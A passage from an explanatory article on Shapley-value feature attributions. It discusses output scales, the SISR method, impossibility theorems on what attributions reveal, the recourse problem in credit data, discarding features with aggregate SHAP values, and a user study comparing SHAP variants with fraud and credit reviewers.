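The total also depends on the scale of the output. Many classifiers compute a score in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no". Suppose the baseline is 0, a probability of 0.5, and two features each add 2. Their attributions sum to 4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.982. Adding 2 to the baseline raises the probability by 0.381, to 0.881, but counting that increase twice would give an impossible probability of 1.26. If the Shapley values are computed for the probability instead, each feature gets 0.241.

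Each pair of attributions has the right sum on its own scale. *We need to explain our explanations* makes the choice of scale explicit by defining Shapley values with a "profit function", which the analyst applies to the model's output.

### Learning a scale on which contributions add up

*Beyond Additivity* (She, 2025) argues that contributions often fail to add up on the scale an analyst uses, and proposes learning a better scale. The method, Sparse Isotonic Shapley Regression (SISR), explains a model's overall performance rather than a single prediction. Its value function might be the R² of a regression on only the features in a subset S.

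By additivity, She means more than efficiency: the attributions must add up for every subset of the features, which rules out interactions. SISR looks for an increasing function T and attributions βᵢ such that, for every S,

T(v(S)) ≈ sum of T(βᵢ) over the features i in S.

Suppose one feature alone is worth 3, another alone is worth 4, and together they are worth 5. The Shapley values are 2 and 3. Squaring makes the contributions additive, since 9 + 16 = 25, so SISR would return 3 and 4. These sum to 7, not 5, on the original scale, so they satisfy efficiency only on the squared scale.

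SISR alternates between two steps until the results settle:

1. Hold T fixed and adjust the transformed attributions to fit the transformed values, using the Shapley kernel weights. Keep only the largest few and set the rest to zero.
2. Hold the attributions fixed and find the increasing T that fits best.

In simulations with ten features, SISR closely recovered six known transformations. With R² as the value function, it estimated a T that curved sharply when features were correlated, and one that was also far from a straight line when features were independent but only 2 of 15 affected the outcome. However, the R² of a linear regression is exactly additive with independent features and unlimited data, so the limited sample or the fitting method probably caused the curvature in the second case.

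She also explained a model of Boston house prices using two value functions, the negative mean squared error and an exponential version that gives less weight to large errors. Under ordinary Shapley values, switching to the exponential version turned distance to employment centers from a minor feature into the leading one and made the attributions of several other features negative. The switch hardly changed SISR's attributions.

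That stability is built in because, apart from its starting point, SISR uses only the order of the subsets from worst to best, and the exponential doesn't change that order. The stability is an advantage if the analyst considers the scale arbitrary, but it isn't evidence that the attributions are right.

On prostate cancer data, ordinary Shapley values ranked the tumor's spread to the seminal vesicles third in importance, with more than 10% of the total, while SISR gave it almost none. The argument for SISR's result is that standard variable-selection methods drop this feature and its p-value in the full regression is 0.6. But those checks measure what a feature adds once all the others are known. Shapley values also include the information it shares with the others, so the disagreement doesn't show that the Shapley values are wrong.

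Even additivity on every subset doesn't always determine how to divide the credit. In the loan example, setting T(0) = 0, T(0.1) = 1, T(0.2) = 2 and T(0.6) = 3 makes the contributions additive, and debts count twice as much as work history. If T(0.2) = 1.5 and T(0.6) = 2.5 instead, the contributions are still additive, but debts count 1.5 times as much. Converting the contributions back to the original scale gives 0.1 for work history and 0.2 for debts in both cases, which is just what each feature contributes alone.

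### What attributions can't reveal about a model

People often read a positive attribution as a prediction about what would happen if the feature changed. If debts raised an applicant's risk score, then paying some off should lower it. Consider two models that use only debt, which has four equally common levels:

| Debt level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 (the applicant) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
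| 3 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The exact Shapley value of debt is 0.2 in both models because it depends only on the applicant's score and the average score used as the baseline, which are 0.6 and 0.4 in both. But reducing the debt by one level lowers the applicant's score to 0.2 in model A and raises it to 0.8 in model B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete (satisfies the efficiency axiom) and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. It also assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily meet. Models in the class must be able to behave differently near the input but keep the same average through offsetting differences elsewhere, as in the table. The baseline must therefore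 give some weight to inputs farther away.

Suppose someone uses the attributions to decide whether a model behaves a certain way near an input, such as whether its score rises with debt. Under these assumptions, the guaranteed rate of correct detections can be no higher than the worst-case rate of false alarms, so the method is not guaranteed to do better than a coin toss. The same limit applies to finding changes that would reverse a decision (recourse) and to detecting whether a model relies on a spurious feature.

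The theorem limits what anyone can infer from attributions that are both complete and linear. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP is both complete and linear.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about most models people use. It also has exceptions. In a linear model, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so one can work out the coefficient and predict the effect of any change. Gradients correctly predict the effect of very small changes in any smooth model. One can also query the model again, and a single extra evaluation at debt level 1 is enough to tell models A and B apart.

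The theorem also doesn't imply that dropping efficiency would help. Every semivalue also assigns 0.2 to debt in both models, because debt adds the same amount to every subset of the other features.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) presents a different impossibility result, which applies to very simple functions with just one group of correlated features. The paper describes this as more surprising than a failure on complex models and proposes attributing predictions to groups of features instead.

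The recourse problem also appears in real credit data. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), SHAP highlighted monthly income in 48.1% of explanations, but changing income alone could reverse the decision in only 20.6% of those cases. For credit utilization, the share of available credit in use, the figure was 10.7%.

### Using attributions for narrower purposes

One reply is that attributions don't have to be useful for every question about a model. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) compares explanations to statistics such as the mean or a p-value, which summarize something complicated and are useful only for particular questions. A p-value is still useful even though people mistake it for the probability that a hypothesis is true. Likewise, an attribution of zero can be correct even if people wrongly conclude that the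 feature is irrelevant.

But Bordt and colleagues don't think this justifies current attribution methods. These methods are all meant to show which features are important, but they often give very different results, so they can't all be measuring the same thing. Bordt and colleagues recommend that researchers state which question a method answers, and use a direct measure where one exists. For example, to find out whether a model is fair, researchers should compute a fairness metric rather than look for small attributions to protected features.

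Exact Shapley values divide the difference between a prediction and a stated baseline according to Shapley's axioms. Any further use needs its own justification. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) provides one for the common scientific practice of averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and dropping features with low averages.

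They first show that the usual procedure can fail. In their example, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the first feature's SHAP value is exactly zero at every data point even though the model's output clearly depends on it. The second feature therefore receives the entire difference between the prediction and the baseline, so the sum is still correct everywhere. This can happen because marginal masking evaluates the model at points off the ring, where its outputs can hide the dependence.

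The remedy is to shuffle each column of the data separately before computing the values, which spreads the points over all combinations of feature values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that if a feature's average attribution is then small, removing the feature has little effect on the predictions. This guarantee holds for KernelSHAP's output even if it estimates the true Shapley values badly, so an inaccurate attribution can still be useful here.

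*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) points to many worked examples where SHAP scores mislead about which features matter. It also argues that experts are prone to error when they check the results for complex models.

### Do standard scores track usefulness to people?

In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) tested eight kinds of Shapley value, which differ in how they fill in masked features. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases from five datasets on maternal health, credit, home loans, income and card fraud.

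For each case, participants saw the model's risk score and the applicant's or customer's data. Except in a control condition, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest attributions with short written reasons. They judged the case risky or not, rated their confidence, and marked the explanation as clear or confusing. The order was random, and the analysis adjusted for the difficulty of the case and the reviewer's experience.

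The table shows four of the eight variants. The last three columns are odds ratios, so 1.58 means 58% higher odds. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues measured clarity relative to the average explanation, and confidence and accuracy relative to no explanation. Insertion is a version of the inclusion test that measures how quickly the model's certainty rises as features are added back.

| How masked features are filled in | Insertion score | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
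|---|---|---|---|---|
| With zeros | 0.88 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| From the data, each feature separately | 0.75 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| From similar cases | 0.77 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| From cases with chosen model outputs | 0.95 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

The variant with the highest insertion score was among the most confusing, and the clearest variant tied for the lowest score. Across individual cases, none of the standard scores was associated with greater clarity or confidence. Explanations that concentrated credit on a few features were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume such explanations are easier to understand.

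Closeness to the reference Shapley values didn't predict clarity either. The learned explainers for the zero and chosen-output variants matched KernelSHAP's top feature most often, about 90% of the time, but reviewers found these two variants the least clear.

No variant significantly improved the reviewers' accuracy, but several made them more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could lead people to rely too heavily on a model. But the accuracy estimates are imprecise. For the clearest variant, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

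The study also can't show whether a correct sum helps people, because all eight variants are designed to produce one, and the training settings include an efficiency penalty with a weight of 0.1. Reviewers saw only four attributions per case, from datasets with 6 to 54 features, so they couldn't have checked the total. Testing whether a correct sum helps would require showing people all the attributions, with the right total in some cases and the wrong total in others.
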